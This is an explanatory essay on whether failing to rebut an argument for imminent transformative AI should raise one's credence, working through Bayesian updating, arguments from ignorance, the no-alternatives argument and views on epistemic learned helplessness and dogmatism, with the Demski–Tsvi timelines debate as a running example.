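# Should failing to rebut an argument for imminent transformative AI raise one's credence?

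## What the question asks

Several well-known forecasters and commentators argue that artificial intelligence (AI) will transform the world within a few years. Suppose a reader honestly tries to find a flaw in one of these arguments and finds none, but still doubts the conclusion. Should that failure make the reader doubt the conclusion less, and if so, how much less? The question belongs to epistemology, the study of knowledge and reasonable belief. It also comes up in practice, because hardly anyone who reads AI forecasts can check every step of them.

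In Tsvi's *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate between Tsvi and the AI researcher Abram Demski, Demski says that for some years his estimate of when superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in almost every field) would arrive had depended heavily on the last person he had talked to. His median was decades away after conversations with Tsvi, but less than ten years away after conversations with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Tsvi's advice was something like "argue or update", meaning defend the view or change it. This advice is fair only if a person's failure to argue back is decent evidence about who is right, and people disagree about whether it is.

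### The argument in its usual form

The case for transformative AI within a few years has many versions, including the widely read scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published as *AI 2027*. Most of them share four steps:

1. The measured abilities of AI systems rise on a trend.
2. If the trend continues, AI systems will soon be able to do the work of AI researchers.
3. Once they do that work, AI progress speeds up.
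4. Far stronger systems follow, soon enough and strong enough to transform the world.

Opponents describe it in much the same way. The blog post *you can ignore that ai 2027 forecast* sets out and attacks nearly the same sequence, and calls the end point "takeoff".

For the first step, defenders often cite METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that this length doubled about every 196 days over the whole record and about every 131 days from 2023 onwards. The faster rate is roughly a sevenfold increase each year. However, METR had few tasks left that the newest models could not do, so the task set is nearing the limit of what it can measure.

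The second step extends trends like this one. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) tried several extrapolations to a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Their simple models gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, and all the forecasters involved now think 2027 is likely, provided nobody deliberately slows development.

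Evidence for the third step moved them most. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. As Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 times when one includes models from other companies.

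The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel is an example of the fourth step. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects automated research to pack so much progress into one year that AI will match or beat the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He attributes the change to three months of debating the question and watching AI progress in areas with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

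In this report, **transformative AI** means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, and "imminent" means within about ten years. The term "transformative AI" comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, applied it to AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser writes in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who read this definition misunderstand it, so Karnofsky's more concrete versions are useful. One is AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition. Another is AI that could do the jobs that made up most of the world's full-time employment in 2016, at about the cost of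 human workers. A system could qualify without being able to do everything a person can, so the term is broader than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) or "superintelligence", which many forecasters prefer.

### What a failed search is worth

A **credence** is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. A **failed rebuttal** occurs when someone seriously tries to find a flaw in an argument and does not find one.

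The standard tool for asking how far an observation should move a credence is Bayes' rule. It is simplest in terms of odds, as in Arbital's *Bayes' rule*:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1. The prior odds are the odds before the observation, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The **likelihood ratio** is how probable the observation is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false.

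Suppose someone buying a used car gives even odds that it is sound. A mechanic who always passes a sound car, but misses a serious fault one time in five, inspects it and finds nothing wrong. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.2, or 5, so the odds rise from 1:1 to 5:1 and the buyer's credence that the car is sound rises from 0.50 to about 0.83. If the buyer, who knows nothing about cars and would miss a serious fault perhaps nineteen times in twenty, looks under the bonnet instead and finds nothing wrong, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.95, or about 1.05. The credence then rises only from 0.50 to 0.51.

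Both searches ended the same way, but they provided very different amounts of evidence. Medical tests raise the same issue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* uses "sensitivity" for the probability that a test comes back positive when the patient has the disease. A reader looking for flaws is also a kind of test, with some sensitivity to the flaws that arguments of this sort actually have. Few readers know how sensitive they are to flaws in arguments about a subject as new as automated AI research.

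Sometimes outsiders can't examine part of the evidence for an argument. For example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about acceleration. An outsider's failure to find fault with that evidence should therefore count for very little. Failing to find fault with the inferences METR draws from public data can count for more, because anyone can check them.

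### Four things a reader may learn

People who say "I couldn't refute it" often run together several observations, each with its own likelihood ratio.

The weakest evidence is that the argument exists. Somebody will write a detailed case for almost any dramatic claim, true or false, if enough people care about it. Anyone who knows that many clever people work on AI forecasting will not be much surprised by another long document arguing for short timelines, whether or not its conclusion is right.

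The argument may also seem convincing, which is a fact about the reader's reaction. AI Impacts surveyed members of the public for *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* and found that how compelling people thought an argument was only loosely related to how much it changed their minds. Feeling convinced is evidence to the extent that true arguments produce that feeling more often than false ones do, but good prose and a confident author can produce it too.

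In a failed rebuttal proper, the reader has looked for a flaw and not found one. How much this should raise their credence depends almost entirely on how likely the search was to find a flaw if there was one. Sempere (2023), in *my highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, borrows an example from economics. The argument is that because the supply of land is fixed, a tax on its value changes nobody's decisions and so causes no waste. This looks airtight and has persuaded many people. Sempere worries that concepts such as "land value" fit the world imperfectly, and that this can cause problems the argument doesn't reveal, for example when somebody has to measure the value. A reader who checks only whether each sentence follows from the one before will miss that sort of flaw. Some terms in the four-step argument, such as "AI progress" and "the work of AI researchers", look at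 least as vulnerable to this problem.

Finally, the reader may learn that nobody has answered the argument. This could be much stronger evidence than the reader's own failure to rebut it, since many people, some of them experts, may have tried. But it is weak evidence if able critics never tried. In the case of imminent transformative AI, the claim is also untrue, at least if an answer means a serious reply. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, gives a sceptic's response to the idea that AI will improve itself at an explosive rate, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a collection of reactions to METR's findings, includes a section on the many sceptics. A reader who knows of these replies and still says that nobody has answered the argument probably means that none of them was persuasive. That is the same reader's judgement, with the same blind spots,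 so it should not count a second time as the verdict of the whole field.

### A flaw in the argument and a false conclusion

Call an argument **good** if its premises are true and do support its conclusion to the degree claimed. An argument can fail to be good while its conclusion is true, because there may be other reasons to believe the conclusion. So a reader needs two credences, one in the argument and one in what it is an argument for. The law of total probability connects them:

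P(conclusion) = P(good) × P(conclusion if good) + P(not good) × P(conclusion if not good)

Suppose a reader thinks the argument has a 25% chance of being good. If it is good, transformative AI within ten years is 90% likely. If it is not, the probability based on the reader's other evidence is 20%. The reader's credence in the conclusion is then 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.2, or about 38%. Finding a fatal flaw would lower it only to 20%. Failing to find one, with the mechanic's likelihood ratio of 5, would raise the chance that the argument is good to about 63% and the credence in the conclusion to about 64%. With the car buyer's ratio of 1.05, the credence in the conclusion would stay at about 38%.

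Demski's debate with Tsvi includes an argument whose flaw did not refute its conclusion. Demski had pointed out that successive language models wrote like a schoolchild, then an undergraduate, then a graduate student, and argued that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around the human level. Tsvi replied that the models learn mostly from text written by humans, so a stall somewhere in the human range would be no coincidence. Demski agreed that this invalidated the argument as written. He kept his short timelines because they also rested on the fact that AI companies had twice changed their training methods in ways that raised the limit on what models could learn. This isn't stubborn if he already had the second reason and it is strong enough to support his conclusion without the first. It would be a bad sign if he produced a new reason each time an old one was refuted.

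It also matters whether a critic disputes the premises or the link between them and the conclusion. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, disputes the link. He grants that AI systems are starting to automate mathematical proof but sees very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions or find new fields of enquiry. If AI research needs those abilities, success at proofs is weaker evidence that AI can do it than the four-step argument requires. Patel answers that AI companies mostly need to know whether a training recipe works, so the ability to solve well-defined problems helps them a great deal.

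One can also argue against the conclusion without addressing the argument. Tsvi does this by claiming that a very strong mind needs a large stock of algorithmic ideas, that evolution found its stock through an immensely rich search, and that human researchers have few such ideas so far. If that is right, transformative AI is probably not close and something in the four steps must be wrong, but one can accept the claim without knowing which step. A reader can therefore fail to rebut an argument and still have good grounds for rejecting its conclusion. Those grounds belong in the prior odds, and how far the failed rebuttal can raise those odds again depends on the likelihood ratio.

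### Belief and action

What to believe about transformative AI is a different question from what to do about it. In 2016 Karnofsky wrote that he had seen no data or arguments that should give anyone confidence about timelines, but he put the probability of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more. That modest figure was important to his plan to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority for Open Philanthropy. Someone at 10% and someone at 60% might well fund the same research. People also have to act before they are certain, as Mowshowitz argues in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. He was replying to a physicist who, in his view, wanted a forecasting model to meet the standards of physics before anyone relied on it for life decisions.

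The question is whether failing to rebut an argument for imminent transformative AI should raise a reader's credence in its conclusion, whatever the reader then decides to do. A small chance of an enormous event may justify a good deal of preparation, but the size of the event does not make it more likely.

The three main answers are to update, to hold firm and to defer. On the first, a reader who has honestly searched for flaws and found none should raise their credence in the conclusion, because a search is more likely to find nothing when the argument is good. On the second, a reader may keep roughly the credence they had before, because most readers also fail to rebut clever arguments for false conclusions. On the third, a reader who cannot judge the argument well should give their own verdict little weight and move towards the credences of informed people who can.

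## The case for updating when no rebuttal can be found

A reader puts the chance of transformative AI within ten years at 28% and then looks for a flaw in the four-step argument. If finding a serious flaw would lower her credence, finding none must raise it, because her current credence is an average of the credences she might end up with. This is the strongest argument for updating, and it doesn't depend on any view about AI.

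### The averaging argument

Write C for the conclusion and F for "the search finds a flaw". The law of total probability gives:

P(C) = P(F) × P(C if F) + P(not F) × P(C if not F)

P(C) is the average of the two later credences, weighted by P(F) and P(not F), so if one credence is lower than P(C), the other must be higher.

The proof assumes only that both outcomes were possible. The rule is usually named after Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, which illustrates it with witch trials. In 1631 Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, wrote that accusers took a wicked life as proof of a woman's guilt, and a virtuous life as proof too, since witches try hard to look virtuous. A sceptic about AI makes the same mistake if he counts both clumsy and polished arguments for short timelines against the claim, the clumsy ones because they suggest there is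 no case and the polished ones because they suggest good salesmanship. Polish may count against an argument, but then clumsiness must count in its favour.

The averaging argument leaves open how large the rise should be. Rearranging the equation shows what the size depends on:

rise after a failed search = fall after finding a flaw × P(F) / P(not F)

The reader can estimate every term on the right-hand side before she starts looking for a flaw. Suppose her credence is 28%, she gives herself an 80% chance of finding a flaw, and finding one would lower her credence to 20%. Then failing to find one must raise it to 60% to balance the possible fall. If she gave herself only a 10% chance of finding a flaw, with the same eight-point fall if she found one, failing to find one would raise her credence by less than one point.

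A confident sceptic who says that the argument is obviously wrong, and that an afternoon's reading would show why, is committed to a large update if he finds no flaw. He may be right that 60% is absurd, but then he must give up one of the two figures that led to it, and most likely he was never that sure of finding the flaw.

The averaging argument doesn't apply to someone whose credence would stay the same if she found a flaw, for example because she never gave the argument any weight. It also has little force for many people whose credence starts very low. If someone's credence is 1%, it can fall by at most one percentage point, so it can rise by at most one point too, unless she thought she would probably find a flaw. The philosopher Jeremy Fantl, who defends holding firm, is mostly concerned with people who think they know that the conclusion is false.

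### A novice and an expert

How far the credence should rise depends on how good the person searching is at finding flaws. Suppose the argument has a 30% chance of being good, and the conclusion is 70% likely if it is good and 10% likely if it isn't. The reader's credence in the conclusion before the search is then 28% (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1). Suppose also that novices and experts both mistakenly see a flaw in a good argument 5% of the time, and that in a bad argument a novice finds a flaw 20% of the time and an expert 80%.

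| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of "finding" a flaw in a good argument | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of finding a flaw in a bad argument | 20% | 80% |
| Overall chance of finding a flaw | 15.5% | 57.5% |
| Credence in the conclusion after finding a flaw | 16% | 12% |
| Credence in the conclusion after a failed search | 30% | 50% |

When a novice looks for a flaw and finds none, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, which raises the chance that the argument is good from 30% to 34%. When an expert finds none, the ratio is 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, which raises the chance from 30% to 67%. These figures are invented, and only experiments can show how often real reviewers miss flaws.

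Even a perfect search that found no flaw could raise the credence only to 70%, because in this example a good argument still leaves a 30% chance that the conclusion is false. The novice learns much more from finding a flaw, which lowers her credence by 12 points, than from finding none, which raises it by two. Both updates depend on the low rate of false alarms. A novice who dislikes the conclusion, and so mistakenly finds flaws in 20% of good arguments too, learns nothing either way.

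The rises and falls cancel out only from the reader's own point of view, before she knows whether the argument is good. An expert will end up at 48% on average if the argument is good and at 19% if it is bad. For a novice, the averages are 30% and 27%. So updating tends to move people in the right direction, but it barely moves novices. The blog post *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* illustrates the same pattern with two rival statistical models, where credence in a model rises on average if that model is true and falls if its rival is true.

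The calculation assumes that the result of the search is evidence about the conclusion only because it is evidence about the quality of the argument. If so, someone who already knew whether the argument was good would have no reason to change her credence on hearing whether a search had found a flaw. Real searches often break this assumption. A reader might notice that an argument relies on METR's doubling time for the whole record and ignores the faster rate since 2023. Correcting this flaw makes short timelines more likely. Or she might find no flaw, but come across Tsvi's case that human researchers lack most of the ideas a very strong mind needs, and end up less convinced than when she started. In both cases she has learned something about AI as well as about the argument, and she needs a separate likelihood ratio for what she learned about AI.

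### Counting the same failure twice

One might object that the reader already raised her credence when she heard the argument and it seemed sound. An argument that seems sound to her is more or less one in which she can see no flaw, so raising her credence again because she can't rebut it would count one observation twice.

This is right about a reader whose "search" consisted of thinking over her first impression. The mistake can be large. An expert who moves from 28% to 50% after a failed search, and then applies the ratio of 4.75 again because the argument "holds up", ends at 64%.

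But the objection doesn't apply to a search that is really new. Suppose a first reading exposes one in five bad arguments, and a week of further checking raises the total to four in five. The week then catches three quarters of the bad arguments that the reading missed. That makes it a serious test, so its result warrants a separate update. The reader only needs to estimate how likely the week was to expose a flaw she had missed on the first reading.

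Failed searches by several people provide more evidence when their mistakes are unrelated. Nine novices with unrelated mistakes would together provide about as much evidence as one expert, since nine likelihood ratios of 1.19 multiply to about 4.75. One novice who searched nine times would provide little more than she did the first time, because she would keep missing the same flaws.

Sceptics can double count too. The 30% in the example already reflects the fact that many dramatic arguments turn out to be bad, so a sceptic who starts there can't use that fact again to dismiss a failed search for a rebuttal.

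### Arguments from ignorance

Updating on a failed rebuttal closely resembles the argument from ignorance, which logic textbooks warn against. A standard example is "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't." *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) compares this with "This drug is safe, because no-one has found any side effects." The drug argument also relies on negative evidence, but it is reasonable if somebody has run proper trials.

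Hahn and colleagues give a Bayesian explanation. The strength of an argument from ignorance depends on the prior credence, the test's sensitivity, and its "selectivity", which is the probability that it finds nothing when there is nothing to find. They think the ghost argument is weak because people have a low prior for ghosts and no test that is good at detecting them. Oaksford and Hahn (2004) had already concluded in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. Hahn and Oaksford (2006) argue in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* that logic tends to give all-or-nothing verdicts on a form of argument, while probability can explain why some arguments of that form are convincing and others worthless.

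A reader's failure to find flaws in an argument is evidence for it if the reader's sensitivity and selectivity add up to more than 1. The sum is 1.75 for the expert in the example and 1.15 for the novice. It is exactly 1 for the novice who dislikes the conclusion and sees flaws everywhere, so that novice's search provides no evidence. "I couldn't find a flaw" is therefore not a fallacy, but from a novice it is weak evidence, closer to the ghosts example than to the drug trial.

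If the evidence is that other people have reported no flaw, its strength also depends on how complete the reports are. Hahn and colleagues give the example of a staff picnic whose organiser says that Smith hasn't declined. This is no evidence that Smith is coming if nobody has replied to the invitation yet, but if everybody has replied, he is coming. Similarly, the strength of "nobody has refuted the argument" as evidence depends on what share of able critics have examined the argument and would have spoken up if they had found a flaw.

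They also tested whether people reason like this. In one experiment, 73 students and staff at Cardiff University read short dialogues on topics such as privatising public transport, and rated from 0 to 10 how convinced a character should be. The reliability of the source had the largest effect. The average was 5.6 when the evidence came from a reliable source, such as a research body, and 3.2 when it came from a less reliable one, such as passers-by in a television interview. Whether the claim was positive or negative changed the average by only about a quarter of a point. In another experiment, on inferences of the same form as the ghost argument, the average was 3.4, but it rose to 6.2 when the evidence was a library catalogue, which people expect to be fairly complete. Such ratings show what people find convincing, which can be mistaken, but they moved in the direction that Bayes' rule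 requires.

### The no alternatives argument

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) prove a similar result about scientific theories in *The No Alternatives Argument*. Physicists sometimes trust a theory they can't yet test, partly because years of effort have produced no alternative that fits the data. They reasoned this way about the Higgs mechanism from the 1980s, before experiments found the particle in 2012. The paper works out when such reasoning is sound.

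Their idea is that nobody knows how many workable alternatives to a theory exist. If there were many, scientists would probably have found one, so their failure suggests that there are few. And if there are few, scientists had fewer wrong theories to fall for, so the one they have is more likely to be right. By "right" they mean that the theory fits all past and future observations. They prove that the failure to find an alternative raises the probability that the theory is right, given five conditions:

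1. For someone who knew how many alternatives there were, the failure to find one would say nothing more about whether the theory is right.
2. The number of alternatives is independent of how hard the problem is for the scientists working on it.
3. Having more alternatives never makes failure more likely, and having a harder problem never makes it less likely.
4. Having more alternatives never makes the theory more likely to be right.
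5. The number of alternatives is uncertain, and for at least two of the possible numbers, the smaller one makes both failure and the theory strictly more likely.

The second condition turns out to be dispensable: *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) proves a more general theorem without it.

The theorem covers failed rebuttals if one replaces "alternatives" with "serious flaws" and "the theory is right" with "the conclusion is true". The first condition then becomes the assumption that a search bears on the conclusion only through the quality of the argument. The theorem is more general than the novice and expert example because it allows for any number of flaws instead of sorting arguments into good and bad.

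However, it guarantees only that the probability rises, and Dawid and colleagues point out that a failed search also supports a rival explanation, that the problem is too hard for the people working on it. The probability of this explanation may rise more than that of the theory. Suppose a reader thinks she is equally likely to be a novice or an expert at judging AI forecasts. After a failed search for a rebuttal, her credence in the conclusion should rise from 28% to 37%, while her credence that she is a novice should rise from 50% to 67%, almost twice as much in percentage points.

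Philosophers also disagree about whether the effect is ever large enough to matter. In *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, Vasudev Menon (2019) objected that it is significant only given implausible priors for the number of alternatives. In *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, Dawid (2021) replied that the necessary priors are plausible in a successful research field, where similar theories have repeatedly passed tests, which suggests that alternatives are scarce. Detailed arguments about when AI will transform the world have a much shorter track record, so a reader has less evidence about how likely the next one is to be good.

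### Ideal reasoners don't need to search

A more technical objection is that probability theory describes an ideal reasoner, so it seems odd to use her rules to tell ordinary people how to respond to a failed search for a mistake. In the standard theory every logical truth has probability 1, so she already knows everything that follows from her beliefs, a property philosophers call logical omniscience. She would see at once whether the steps of an argument follow from one another, so she would never need to look for a mistake in the reasoning and could learn nothing by failing to find one.

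Part of the answer is that many possible flaws are factual rather than logical. Even someone with perfect logic could be unsure, for example, whether success at well-defined tasks carries over to AI research.

A reader can treat her own search for logical flaws as a measurement. "I will look for a week and find nothing" is an ordinary prediction about a person, and it is more likely to come true if there is no flaw to find. Similarly, when people add up a long bill twice, getting the same total again is a reason to trust it, even though logic already determines the answer.

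The drawback of this reply is that a reader who gives a 30% chance to something logic already settles has broken the rules that ideal reasoners follow, so she can't appeal to those rules as a whole. But the averaging argument requires only that her credences in the conclusion and in the possible outcomes of her search fit together. If they don't, then before she has learned anything, she expects her credence to move in a particular direction, which is a bad sign in anybody. A harder problem is that careful thought can turn up possibilities she had never considered, and no equation she wrote down beforehand will cover those.

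### "Argue or update"

Abram Demski's 2025 debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen shows that updating can be messy in practice. Demski's timelines had followed whoever he last talked to. Yudkowsky's averaging rule counts against that habit, because if Demski could foresee which way Benson-Tilsen or Kokotajlo would push him, he should already have made the change. The debate doesn't establish why he kept shifting, but a likely explanation is that he treated his failure to answer someone on the spot as a much more thorough search for a rebuttal than it was.

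This time he chose to argue at length. He began with a probability of 50% to 60% for around 2030. Tsvi put it at about 1% or lower, and said 15% would have seemed much less strange to him.

Much of the debate was about novelty. Tsvi said that language models did badly on truly new problems and asked why anyone should expect that to change. Demski agreed about the models of the time, which could explain textbook category theory but made basic mistakes when he asked them to apply it in a new way. But he pointed to research in which a model saw only the inputs and outputs of an unknown function and could sometimes write the function's code. Tsvi thought this showed only that the model could attach a label to ideas it already had. They never agreed on what would count as creativity, and Demski worried that sceptics could keep redefining it as whatever AI can't do yet.

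They also argued about data, since language models learn from far more words than any child hears. Demski cited the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on a human-sized amount of text and have matched GPT-2, an early language model. Tsvi replied that GPT-2 was much worse than current models. Demski answered that his own earlier view had implied that even matching GPT-2 with so little text was impossible. Demski seems to have won this point, but it gave Tsvi little reason to change his mind, since he later called the whole matter a sideline.

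Mateusz Bagiński, who had attended an earlier live debate between the two, raised a different worry, which was that Demski could suggest a fix for each shortcoming of language models that Tsvi named, but ought to expect further shortcomings that nobody had named yet. Demski replied that AI developers can fail and retry as often as they like. Bagiński answered in the comments that the claim in dispute was a probability of at least 60% by 2030, and that retries take time. He seems to be right, because unlimited retries are a good reason to expect success eventually but a much weaker reason to expect it within five years.

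None of these exchanges ended in a refutation that both men accepted. Demski changed his mind near the end, when he wrote out step by step what would have to happen. By his count, AI companies found a major new training method about every two years, which left time for only one or two more before AI itself had to be speeding up the research. Spending on ever larger training runs would also reach its limits around 2028. So either one or two new methods would have to produce AI capable of major innovations, or larger training runs would have to do so before the money ran out. He wasn't sure this was plausible, and he lowered his estimate from 50% to about 30%.

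Demski had read two sceptical essays by then, but he had mentioned most of these considerations earlier in the debate. An ideal reasoner would have put them together at the start, but Demski had to write them down first. The fall of 20 points suggests that, for ordinary people, an honest search can matter a lot even when it uncovers no new facts.

Tsvi did not update. He said he couldn't explain, in terms a believer would accept, how anyone got even to 30%, and Demski said he had never thought his arguments ought to convince people. Failing to follow an argument is different from failing to rebut it and is no evidence that the argument is good. Tsvi also thought he had found a flaw, because Demski had given little evidence that current methods contain most of the ideas a very strong mind needs. If he is right, the averaging argument gives him no reason to raise his credence. How much he should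 trust that judgment depends on how often he mistakenly sees flaws in good arguments.

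## The case for holding firm against an argument one cannot answer

Tsvi kept his credence because he thought he had found a flaw in the case for short timelines. Many people who reject that case have found no flaw in it. They can accept the averaging argument, which implies only that a failed search for a flaw should raise one's credence by some amount, and reply that for people like them the amount is close to zero.

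### Being convinced by everything

The blogger Scott Alexander gives a personal version of this reply in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young he read fringe history, and he thinks Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos* is about the best example. Velikovsky's account seemed so obviously correct that he hardly bothered to look for rebuttals. When he did read them, he couldn't believe he had been so foolish. The replies to the rebuttals then convinced him again, and this went on for several more rounds.

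Alexander escaped this by reading other fringe historians. One explained the story of Noah's Flood as a memory of the fall of Atlantis. Others attributed it to a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation, or giant waves from a meteor strike. Each theory seemed practically proven, but they couldn't all be true. Alexander decided that he was gullible about ancient history. He didn't want to spend thirty years studying the Near East, so he accepts what professors of archaeology believe, even when he hears a clever argument against it.

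Alexander calls his own attitude epistemic learned helplessness, after the psychological term for the state of someone who has failed so often that they stop trying. He defends it in Bayesian terms, arguing that if a false argument sounds just as convincing to him as a true one, the likelihood ratio is 1 and he should keep his prior.

He could estimate that ratio without knowing any ancient history. If five theories contradict one another and all five seem unanswerable to him, he has failed to answer at least four false ones. A reader of AI forecasts can try the same test by reading the best case for transformative AI by 2030, and then the best case that it is many decades away. If she can't answer either, she has failed to rebut at least one argument for a false conclusion. That is a small sample, but most people know even less about how well they judge such arguments.

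The journalist Sigal Samuel described a similar experience in Vox in 2025. Samuel had been reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everybody, alongside writers who think AI is a "normal technology" that society will adapt to as it did to electricity. Samuel trained in philosophy and usually finds it easy to compare an argument with its counterargument. This time Samuel found each side compelling while reading it and struggled to keep both in mind, as with the drawing that looks like a duck one moment and a rabbit the next. Samuel concluded that each side was a worldview, made up of assumptions, values and ways of reading evidence, and that one has to examine these parts separately to see whether any is faulty.

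This dispute was mainly about catastrophe, but the same thing can easily happen with timelines. In that case a reader should make no update on balance, though not quite for Alexander's reason. Two arguments that each deserve some weight can cancel out. If the case for short timelines has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and the case against them 1/1.5, a reader who has studied both should end up where she started. Someone who has read only the first should allow for the second in advance if she expects to find it about as convincing.

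### Who should follow an argument where it leads

Alexander trusts his own reasoning on most subjects and reserves helplessness for "infamously deceptive arguments in fields I know little about". But he thinks most people need to be much more guarded. He says he could out-argue an average uneducated person, and so could a politician or a dishonest businessman. The sensible defence for the uneducated person is to refuse to be talked into anything that sounds weird.

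Alexander argues that people should learn to follow arguments to their conclusions only after learning all the skills for telling which arguments are right. The people he knows who are best at following arguments this way are also the cleverest, and he suspects this is because doing so goes badly for everyone else. Even the cleverest make exceptions. Alexander has never heard a coherent answer to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, which gives reasons to think that we may be living in a computer simulation, but he has never met anyone who fully accepts it and lives accordingly.

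He also defends doctors who ignore exciting new research. Someone once complained to him about such doctors, then almost immediately complained that 50% to 90% of medical studies are wrong. If the second complaint is true, the doctors are right to wait for studies to be repeated and for the institutions that evaluate them to weigh in.

This attitude leads people to reject unusual arguments that happen to be right. Alexander accepts that people who never develop it are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky. But he thinks they are also the only ones who can discover that something basic is wrong and talk about it until normal people start to consider it. If transformative AI is a few years away, someone who dismisses every weird claim will find out late. The attitude also protects whatever a person already believes. As Alexander points out, "astrology doesn't work" sounds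 weird to people who grew up among believers in astrology.

Alexander's argument also has a gap. He says he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that a fringe historian was right, but a likelihood ratio of 1 only means that he should keep his prior. This makes little difference for Velikovsky's theories, which have a tiny prior, but it matters a great deal for AI, where a reader who starts at 10% stays at 10% and one who starts at 50% stays at 50%. Learned helplessness therefore doesn't favour sceptics, since a believer who can't answer a sceptical essay can appeal to it just as well. Alexander later helped to write *AI 2027*, which is consistent with his earlier essay because it tells people to distrust their judgement only in fields where they are easy to fool.

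If the ratio is exactly 1, the reader should not update at all. That is plausible for a novice reading a professional persuader, but it is an extreme case. Most readers can spot some bad arguments, and a reader who rejects even a few more bad arguments than good ones should raise their credence a little when they can't rebut one.

### Fantl's case for dogmatism

In *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), Jeremy Fantl defends the stronger claim that a person can know an argument's conclusion is false without having any idea where the argument goes wrong.

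His target is a common view of open-mindedness. On that view, someone who spends time on an argument, finds each step compelling and can't expose a flaw ought to become less confident that the conclusion is false. Fantl calls an argument that passes this test "apparently flawless", and a person who wouldn't budge in those circumstances "closed-minded". He thinks being closed-minded is often right. He calls an argument "misleading" if its conclusion is false, and the subject matter he has in mind is the "controversial lay proposition", meaning a disputed claim on a subject in which the believer has no special training. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

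1. For any controversial lay proposition you know, there could easily be an apparently flawless argument against it.
2. If there could easily be one, then actually meeting one will sometimes make no difference to whether you know the proposition.
3. So if you know such a proposition, you will sometimes still know it after meeting an apparently flawless argument against it.
4. People do know some controversial lay propositions, and not just barely.
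5. So people sometimes know that a proposition is true in spite of an apparently flawless argument against it.

Fantl calls the first premise the Principle of Modesty. On any controversial subject, clever people want to persuade others, and they often use methods that a layperson can't judge. Somebody who has spent a career answering Holocaust deniers may be entitled to think they could answer any new argument, but few people know any controversial subject that well. Fantl quotes the philosopher Tom Kelly on a related point. People who can't find a flaw in an argument have to decide what best explains their failure, and sometimes that is their own limitations.

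The second premise is about surprise. Fantl borrows an example from *The Lord of the Rings*, in which Sam sees in a magic mirror that his home is in trouble and wants to rush back. Galadriel reminds him that he already knew this might be happening when he chose to go on. Someone who holds a belief while knowing that there are probably clever arguments against it has likewise already accepted that one might turn up. Most people know that things move, even though they can't say what is wrong with Zeno's arguments that nothing does.

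Fantl includes the words "not just barely" in the fourth premise because, if a person only just knows something, even a small loss of support might destroy the knowledge.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise. Fantl supports it by arguing that nothing about controversial subjects rules out very strong evidence. He also notes that even philosophers who think disagreement should lower people's confidence take care to explain how reasonable belief about disputed questions is possible. On this account, people can in principle know disputed things, but it doesn't identify which ones they know.

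### Why amateurs lose less

In the next chapter Fantl turns the point about surprise into mathematics. One flip that lands heads is hardly any evidence that a coin is weighted, but a thousand heads in a row is overwhelming evidence. For an argument that seems flawless, Bayes' rule gives:

P(misleading if it seems flawless) = P(misleading) × P(seems flawless if misleading) / P(seems flawless)

When the last two probabilities are equal, they cancel, and the reader should be exactly as sure as before that the argument is misleading.

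Suppose two people are each 99% sure that the conclusion of some argument is false. The first is an amateur, who would fail to find a flaw in the argument 70% of the time if its conclusion were true and 60% of the time if it were false. After failing to find one, she should still be 98.8% sure. The second is an expert, whose figures are 95% and 5%. After the same failure, he should drop to about 84%. If knowledge requires about 95% confidence, the amateur still knows that the conclusion is false, but the expert no longer does. The figures are invented, but the result illustrates Fantl's claim that lack of expertise can protect knowledge.

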